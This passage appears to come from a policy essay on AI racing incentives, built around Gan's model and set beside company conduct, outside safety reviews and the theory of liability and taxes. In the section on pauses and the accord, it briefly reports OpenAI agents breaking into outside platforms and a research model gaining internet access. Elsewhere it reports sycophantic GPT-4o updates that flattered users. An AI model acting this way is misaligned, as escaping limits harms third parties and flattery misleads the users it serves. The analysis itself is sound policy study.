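The first part is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%. The second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The total is 8.25%, which Gan gives as 8.3%. Under a rule that applies to all three developers, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%, because one of them will win the prize whatever the pace. A racing developer therefore needs about 33 times as much safety to accept a month's delay.

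The formula follows from what a developer gains by saving a month. Earlier income is worth 0.25% of the company's value, and better odds of winning the prize are worth another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. But the developer counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by three times 2.75%, or 8.25%.

### Taking away the externality or the prize

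Gan then removes the reasons for hurrying one at a time. The 37-month figure in the table comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1% research share.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
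| Speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, which makes the prize look like the bigger problem. But if the developers already count all the hazard they add, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39%. The two figures average 65%.

The order matters because the two problems multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. The developers in this model are also racing for profit, so profit and the race are not entirely separate causes of the risk.

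The developers in Gan's model count the losses of all three companies but not the harm to everyone else, so the 33% does not estimate the danger that would remain under full liability. If they also had to count a loss to the public worth ten times the whole industry, the same formula implies that their hurdle would fall from 2.75% to 0.25%, as low as under Gan's common rule. A large enough charge could therefore offset both the contest and the externality, though somebody would have to collect it before the catastrophe destroyed the companies. A common rule that also counted harm to the public would be stricter than Gan's.

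Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. A promise by all three to slow down would not hold without enforcement, because each could gain by speeding up again. Audits that set no limit on speed, like those in the voluntary White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026, would not remove the reason to hurry.

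Requiring developers to devote computing power to safety lowers the risk, but they undo part of the benefit by doing more capability research. If each of the three had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, all would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule would allow, and the risk would fall to 54%. Adding a common rule on research would lower it to 4%.

In the model, open publication would reduce total research to the level of the common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would end. Each developer's research would also speed up the whole industry, so the developer would weigh the full hazard against the full benefit of arriving sooner.

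This result depends on complete and immediate publication. A delay of a few months would give the discoverer a head start, and a company that kept some findings secret would have a reason to race again. Releasing finished AI models for anyone to download would not meet the condition, since the developer could keep its newest methods to itself. Publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect the economic model leaves out.

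### How the answer changes with the danger

These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from the AI Futures Project's illustration of an unrestrained transition, and other inputs are Gan's assumptions. Gan also runs the model with a 25% risk at full speed. Some figures below are calculated from the paper's percentages and formulas.

| Result | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
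|---|---|---|
| Cut in hazard that a racing developer demands for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk if each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 33% | About 8% |
| Risk if speed wins no prize | 12% | About 10% |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Length of the transition under a common rule | 69 months | About 48 months |
| Average part of the gap due to the contest | 65% | 44% |

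At the lower level of danger, making developers account for the hazard helps slightly more than removing the prize. Someone who thinks AI is moderately dangerous therefore has more reason to expect liability to work than someone who thinks catastrophe is likely.

If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the developers would race even without the contest, spending at least half their computing power on capability research because they want their income sooner and ignore one another's losses. Gan notes that in surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI are 5–10%. The model's figure should be higher because it assumes a transition at full speed, but 75% is far from a consensus view.

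Gan also inferred the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. Gan assumed that racing developers spend 50% on research, calculated how much of this the other motives can explain, and attributed the rest to the prize. The calculation therefore cannot show that real companies hurry because of the prize. Their executives may instead think the danger is smaller than Gan assumes. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value and the contest were equally strong, the racing risk would be 49% instead of 75%.

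The benefit of delay also depends on safety knowledge continuing to grow while capability grows slowly. Gan's model assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power and that researchers learn as quickly from weak models as from strong ones. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, it would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and there would be no reason to slow down even under a common rule. The model therefore cannot settle the disagreement between advocates of a moratorium and people who think safety research needs more capable systems.

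### More companies, and a cautious public one

Competition tends to add danger in these races, although it usually gives customers lower prices and better products. In Gan's main scenario, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. When a rival joins, each developer has more competitors to take the prize from and takes a smaller share of the danger into account.

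Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed.

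The number of companies also affects whether each expects to gain from achieving AGI, which it does only below a critical number. Above that number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the companies race anyway. In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a company will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

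A company can have a financial reason to join a race to AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose AGI would earn the winner $10 billion if it went well, but has a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs every company $20 billion. The winner's expected gain is $6 billion and its expected loss is $8 billion, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. If a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out still expects to lose $8 billion. Joining cuts that expected loss to $5 billion, assuming the company has an even chance of winning and its entry doesn't change the risk of catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the related point that a catastrophe which hits both rivals equally doesn't affect the comparison between coming first and coming second.

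Executives who are spending billions on AI development can still honestly ask for regulation, because they may want a rule that stops every company even though they would lose by stopping alone. But the request does not prove good faith, since a company can also benefit from rules that keep out new competitors.

Taking resources away from companies does not always make them safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but lowers the risk of doom when the number of companies is below the critical number and raises it when the number is above. In a small industry, more computing power can leave a company with enough to pursue both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore raise the risk in such an industry, unless the law also controlled how companies used the computing power they had left.

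In one model, a company may be able to get its rivals to slow down by convincingly committing to caution, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up when the prize is small relative to the rest of a company's value.

A publicly funded developer that puts safety first can also help, because it might reach AGI more safely itself and can make the private companies more cautious. But the paper finds that public entry improves welfare only "in some environments". The public developer is also one more competitor, which adds pressure to hurry under the paper's result about competition, so the benefit of its caution has to outweigh that pressure.

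For that to happen, the public developer would probably need a real chance of winning, and private companies would need to believe that it would stay cautious even when it fell behind. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is "advancing a similar model", but the Swiss AI system, Apertus, is too far behind the frontier to show whether a public developer would slow the leading companies. A government that entered the race for national prestige would be even further from the cautious developer in the economic model.

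### When companies slow down by themselves

The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Whether companies could do this without a government depends on what each expects the others to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. In their model, a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible only when the leading company's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. *Pacing* means advancing no faster than safety research does.

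The result depends on how dangerous racing is, how fast safety improves and how progress affects profits. In the table, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

| Danger of racing | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
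| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

If safety advances at half of top speed, with α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing raises profits by more than the danger lowers their expected value, even when both companies race. Above 1, a company would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two limits, each company paces or races depending on which it expects the other to do.

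Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, as do faster safety research and more patience. The companies in this model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also took account of society's losses. Liability rules could therefore help prevent a race even if they set no speed limit.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and may have a lasting lead by the time its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies can sustain pacing only if this delay in detection is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten it.

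Stuart Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals increased the danger, but the teams in their model chose a safety level once and could not respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond, so information lets one punish the other for speeding up. That assumption better fits an industry in which companies watch one another's releases.

Companies also need to trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops can never restart, and each suspects the other may never stop. If trust is low, both keep going until there is a disaster, but if it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

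With an intermediate level of trust, either outcome is possible, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse. Each company becomes more willing to wait for the other to stop first, because it would soon learn that the other had stopped. Very fast detection solves this problem. A law requiring companies to report their progress would therefore be most useful if the reports were almost immediate.

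The models in both papers include only two companies. With five or more, each would have to trust and watch several rivals, including some that might think the danger is small.

### What a single owner would change

Apart from the cautious public developer, these models include no public owner in the race, so any conclusions about ownership have to be inferred from them. If the American government owned and ran every American developer as one organisation, N in Gan's formula would be 1. The prize term would then vanish, and the hurdle would fall to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

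This would happen even if the government cared only about money, because Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint profits. The advantage comes from having a single owner, so a private monopoly would have it too. Fudenberg and Koh show that even a monopolist keeps advancing until the extra profit no longer justifies the risk to its own business. A public owner would stop sooner only if it counted harm to people outside the business.

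Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public stakes in companies that keep competing, and their private shareholders would still want to race. They would keep half of any prize and half of everything else the company was worth, so the prize would be the same fraction of what they owned and π would not change. The public fund could use its votes to resist them, but the bill's clause against coordinating competitors would probably prevent it from setting one pace for all the developers.

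A national owner would end the domestic race but not the foreign one. This is also an inference, but Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), supports it. The paper adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and develops AI at full speed. In this model, if the leading country limited capability research to 0.06%, the rival would overtake it after about 13.6 months.

The leading country could avoid this by choosing a faster common rule, but it would lose most of the safety benefit. Without restraint, the global risk is 80%. The best fixed research share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which lowers the risk to 57%. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the rival's systems. Doubling the research share to 5% and raising safety spending to 25% lowers the risk to 41%, mainly because of the extra safety work.

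Some domestic regulation could increase the danger. In this model, a monthly cap on risk makes the leading country's AI safer but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end of the transition, when models are most dangerous, and lets a less careful rival catch up. The AI Futures Project has proposed a limit of this kind, so the result is a reason for caution about that proposal's design, although different assumptions about the rival could change the result.

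Governments may also race for reasons other than profit. A model from the research organisation RAND suggests that competing states will continue to have incentives to develop AI faster. Public ownership would not remove the fear of military defeat, and might strengthen it by putting the same officials in charge of defence and AI.

Advocates of a moratorium can cite the large benefit of a common rule and how little restraint by one company or country achieves. But Gan's rule slows research without banning it, and its benefit depends heavily on how long people will wait. In the model without foreign rivals, a common rule that could delay the end of the transition by at most 12 months would lower the risk only from 75% to 47%.

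## What AI companies have done when safety and commercial interest conflicted

One clear case of a company giving up money for safety would disprove Robert Armstrong's claim that "profit will win every time", taken literally. Clear cases are hard to find because caution can also be profitable, whether by attracting staff and customers or by keeping regulators away.

Anthropic's chief executive relies on this overlap in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which competition spreads good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He also says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees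 that the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't. Amodei also admits that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads the field, but that leading speeds everyone up.

### Control on paper and in practice

OpenAI started as a nonprofit so that it would not have to earn a return. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it created a business whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the business.

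In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and his staff, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

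The episode suggests that legal control of an AI company gives little real power if the staff can take most of its value elsewhere. It is less informative about safety, because a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

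OpenAI's nonprofit fared better in 2025, when it kept control of the business. OpenAI had announced a plan under which the nonprofit would hold shares in the business but give up control. It dropped the plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, although SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to invest less if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI's charitable status therefore changed a decision with billions of dollars at stake. But much of the pressure came from state officials who enforce charity law, and an ordinary company would not have had to satisfy them.

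In the restructuring that followed in October 2025, investors received ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The OpenAI Foundation kept about 26% of the business, the right to appoint and remove its directors, and a safety committee that can stop a release. Delaware's attorney general also required the directors to consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. These powers are strong on paper, but the boards of the foundation and the business had almost the same members when the new structure began, so the foundation was largely supervising itself.

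There is no comparable public case involving Anthropic's trust. It has used its power to choose directors, among them the technology executives Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, but no reported decision to release or delay a model has depended on its intervention. The trust may do very little, or directors who know it can replace them may avoid decisions it would dislike. Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders take the first view of both Anthropic and OpenAI. They think that market incentives co-opted the companies, and that both are only "theoretically" bound to put their missions before profit.

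### Pauses and delays

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its systems had misbehaved. On August 18, a few weeks after its agents had broken into another company's platform, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

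The pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, but they applied to training, not to the products it was already selling. Fixing a fault that has led to break-ins also protects a company from lawsuits and lost customers, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the executives responded more to the accidents than to the warnings.

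Altman also said in September that OpenAI would put off listing its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay spares the company some pressure from the stock market. But according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who also want a return.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no accident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which he says the company is putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief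 would need to copy it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project sees it as a much smaller step. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group used its model to estimate a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which it thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can keep finding better methods during the six weeks and use them when pretraining starts.

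Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers even if the most dangerous systems arrive almost on schedule. The delay could also make the next model safer without slowing the field, if the security and alignment work succeeds. Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One suspected that it had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a normal lull.

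Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which affects sales more directly. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the transition to far more capable AI, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

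Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is thus willing to accept alone between a sixth and a quarter of what it would accept as a common rule. Gan's model gives reason to expect a gap like this from a developer that fears losing its place, but one would also expect it from a company that wants credit for caution while giving up little.

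Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that relays Reuters' coverage. They had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before. Robert Armstrong's argument implies that shareholders punish caution, but they seem not to have done so here. They may have thought the delay would cost little, or hoped that Amodei's proposals would lead to a law that also slowed his competitors.

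Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and officials then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This episode is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that AI companies always put profit first, although it concerned how a customer would use the models, not how fast the company builds them.

### Promises the companies weakened

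In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to that share. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 to allow itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the danger, and would announce the change publicly. Even with those conditions, the clause lets the least careful developer influence the standard for the others.

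Anthropic made a similar change. In 2023 it promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise, and that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw little sense in the company binding itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. A company can behave better than its written policy requires, but outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to the stricter rule if it decides to be less cautious.

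Companies also set the thresholds at which their own precautions apply, and they can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Updating a threshold may be sensible when the science changes, but the people who decide whether it is work for the company that has to meet the threshold.

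### What outside evaluators found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment in July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess is that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. They give much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

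Reviewers of Anthropic's risk report call it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher level of risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, that reassurance will weaken as Anthropic makes them more capable.

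Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut parts of it, but did neither. A company determined to hide its faults would probably not have invited the review and allowed its publication. The delay to pretraining, meant to improve alignment and security, came within weeks of the review, but Amodei does not say whether METR's criticism influenced the decision.

METR had much better access for its next study, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public cannot examine most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D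 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. The redactions protect Anthropic's lead and may also keep rivals from speeding up, so there are both commercial and safety reasons for them, but they limit public scrutiny.

### Dismissals and resignations at the laboratories

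A dispute at OpenAI also involved dealings with METR. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

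The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Outsiders have not seen the communications, so they cannot tell who is right. Either way, an evaluator that depends on a company's staff for information has reason to worry when the company dismisses some of them over how they provided it.

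Other people left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On October 8 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

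Resignations are one-sided evidence, since people who are content with a company's safety work rarely make news by staying. But they matter to Amodei's Race to the Top, which depends on companies competing for careful staff. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is consistent with that theory. If people like Coxon follow Bengio's advice and leave the frontier companies entirely, none of those companies gains from having treated them well, and the people who remain are likely to be less worried about the danger.

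### Flattery that kept users coming back

The effect of commercial pressure is clearest in everyday products. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

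Every developer faces the same temptation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the flattering model again, even though its answers made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

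OpenAI's later decisions favored safety in some cases and commercial interest in others. When it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who were attached to the model protested, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. The New York Times reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

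Other companies have similar records. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. That October, Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. The ban meant giving up some users, and the company announced it only after families had sued over teenagers' deaths.

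The person harmed is often the customer who chose the product, so these harms are not quite externalities. Competition does not automatically correct them if customers prefer the harmful version. In most of these cases, the company acted after a scandal or lawsuit had made the feature expensive, which supports the argument for liability. This pattern is less reassuring about a catastrophe, which might leave no time for a correction.

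### The White House Accord

The companies' main joint response to the accidents of 2026 was another promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed it with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to establish.

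1. Internal controls monitor each frontier model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
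4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The layers address real weaknesses. The first two are meant to catch failures like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, and METR's reviews show that the third can produce criticism a company would not have published about itself. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. A board committee could therefore receive a damning audit and still approve the next training run.

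Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the accord's force depends mostly on the companies' concern for their reputations, and perhaps on consumer protection law.

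### No frontier developer without investors or rivals

It is hard to measure how much commercial pressure affects safety, because no developer without investors or competitors is as capable as these companies. Public models such as Apertus are too far behind the frontier to serve as a comparison.

In February 2019, while still purely a nonprofit, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it in stages until November. The company has rarely been so cautious with a new model since. But GPT-2 was not a product, so OpenAI lost no sales by withholding it, and it had few serious competitors at the time.

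Google offers a different comparison because it sought profit throughout. By 2021 it had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but it kept it from the public, partly to protect its reputation. Anthropic also finished an early version of Claude before ChatGPT appeared and chose not to release it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public within four months. Bloomberg reported that a senior manager had overruled an internal assessment that Bard was not ready. Google's owners and their desire for profit had not changed, which suggests that competition was much of the reason for the release. But ChatGPT also showed how many people wanted such a product, so expected profit rose at the same time as competition.

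Secrecy also distorts the record, because companies have good reason to publicise a pause and less reason to mention a warning they ignored or a dangerous line of research they dropped. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. No developer has yet faced that decision in public. One that stopped for good would soon no longer count as a frontier developer, so only the companies that kept going would be left to study.

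## When economic theory favours liability, taxes, bans or public ownership

The past conduct of AI companies cannot show how they would behave under laws that do not yet exist. Economists have studied for decades how companies respond to different laws, mostly with factories, prisons and air pollution in mind. Each of their main results depends on assumptions, some of which fit frontier AI much better than others.

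### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the legal economist Steven Shavell (1984), is the standard comparison of lawsuits with safety rules. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about their own risks. It is also usually cheaper to run, since courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must check careful and careless companies alike. Safety rules work better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when its victims might never sue.

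AI developers know more than officials about how they train their models. Their knowledge advantage is smaller for the most serious dangers, because they do not fully understand these themselves.

A more basic problem is that even the largest developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of the cost of an accident that did $10 trillion of harm. If the chance of the accident is 1%, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion. A precaution that halves the chance is worth $50 billion to the public but only $5 billion to the company, so the company will not spend $6 billion on it. Higher damages would make no difference, because the company could not pay them.

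Limited assets can also lead a company to choose a design with greater expected harm. Suppose it has two designs for a new system, one with a 1% chance of a $1 trillion accident and the other with a 0.9% chance of a $10 trillion accident. The expected harm is $10 billion for the first and $90 billion for the second. Either accident would bankrupt the company, so it prefers the second design, which is slightly less likely to do so.

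Harm short of human extinction could reach this scale. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. Jones (2025) uses this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, about 23 times Anthropic's value at its share sale.

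Victims may also have trouble suing. If a criminal plans an attack with the help of several companies' models, a court may be unable to tell which model made the attack possible. If the victims of the $10 trillion accident had only a 50% chance of winning, the precaution would be worth $2.5 billion to the company instead of $5 billion.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that neither liability nor regulation gets the level of care exactly right, because officials lack perfect information and companies discount damages they might escape. Using both is generally better. A rule can require the $6 billion precaution that the company would otherwise skip, and the threat of lawsuits gives the company some reason to deal with dangers the officials missed.

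### Liability in a race

A developer in a race would take enough care only if it had to pay more than the usual damages. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two developers competing for a winner-take-all prize. In a disaster, each would lose an amount D, whichever one caused it, so D does not affect the choice between going first and going second.

Let p be the chance that the system works, V the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment and D the harm a disaster would do to each developer. The developer prefers to go first once pV is greater than I. For the two developers together, deployment is worthwhile only once pV is greater than I + 2(1 − p)D, because a disaster would hurt them both. If whoever causes a disaster must pay a penalty L, the developer waits until pV is greater than I + (1 − p)L. This matches the condition for the two developers together when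 L = 2D.

As an illustration, take a 90% chance of success, a deployment cost of $100 billion and a D of $1 trillion.

| Penalty for causing a disaster | Smallest prize for which the developer would deploy |
|---|---|
| None | $111 billion |
| $1 trillion, the rival's loss | $222 billion |
| $2 trillion, both developers' losses | $333 billion |

The last figure is also the smallest prize that would justify the risk to both companies. Ordinary liability is too low because it covers only harm to others, and the developer expects to suffer its own loss even if it stays out. If a disaster also hurt anyone else, the penalty would have to cover their losses too.

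Nobody could collect such a penalty after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, so David Tan, the paper's author, wants developers to hand over money beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer would forfeit the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Because that loss would be certain, a smaller sum could deter developers equally well. In the example, a $200 billion deposit would have the same effect as a 10% chance of losing $2 trillion. The arrangement would be very close to a licence with an enormous fine, and it would protect the public only if certification were a good test of safety.

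Tan admits that no developer could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the scheme would work best against disasters that society would survive. A developer that expected winning to give it world dominance might also consider the deposit worth paying.

Tan would combine the deposit with an agreement to share the prize. In the example, if the winner had to give the loser a third of the prize, the smallest prize that would lead a developer to deploy would rise to $333 billion, even without a penalty. Since the winner pays only if its system works, nobody has to collect money after a disaster. But the developers would have to believe that a winner with the most powerful technology in the world would keep its promise to share.

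### A tax or a cap

A government that wants less of something harmful can tax it or limit the amount. With perfect information the two are equivalent, because for every limit there is a tax that leads to the same result. In practice, officials do not know how much it will cost companies to be careful. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed in 1974 how to choose between the two under this uncertainty. The average advantage of a tax over a cap is approximately:

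σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

- σ² (sigma squared) measures how uncertain officials are about the cost of an extra unit of caution.
- C″ is how quickly that cost rises as companies become more careful.
- B″ is how quickly the benefit of an extra unit changes. It is normally negative, because the first precautions prevent the most harm. A large negative number means that harm rises steeply as caution falls.

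The first part of the formula is therefore negative and the second positive. A tax is better if C″ is larger than the size of B″, and a cap is better if C″ is smaller. More uncertainty increases the advantage of the better policy but does not change which policy is better.

To see where the two parts come from, suppose that a unit of caution is equally likely to cost $2 billion more or $2 billion less than officials expected, and that C″ is 1. Under a tax, companies take two fewer units of caution than planned when it costs more than expected, and two more when it costs less. This flexibility saves them $2 billion on average. It also makes the level of safety unpredictable, which costs the public an average of $1 billion if B″ is −0.5 and $6 billion if B″ is −3. The tax is therefore $1 billion better in the first case, and the cap is $4 billion better in the second.

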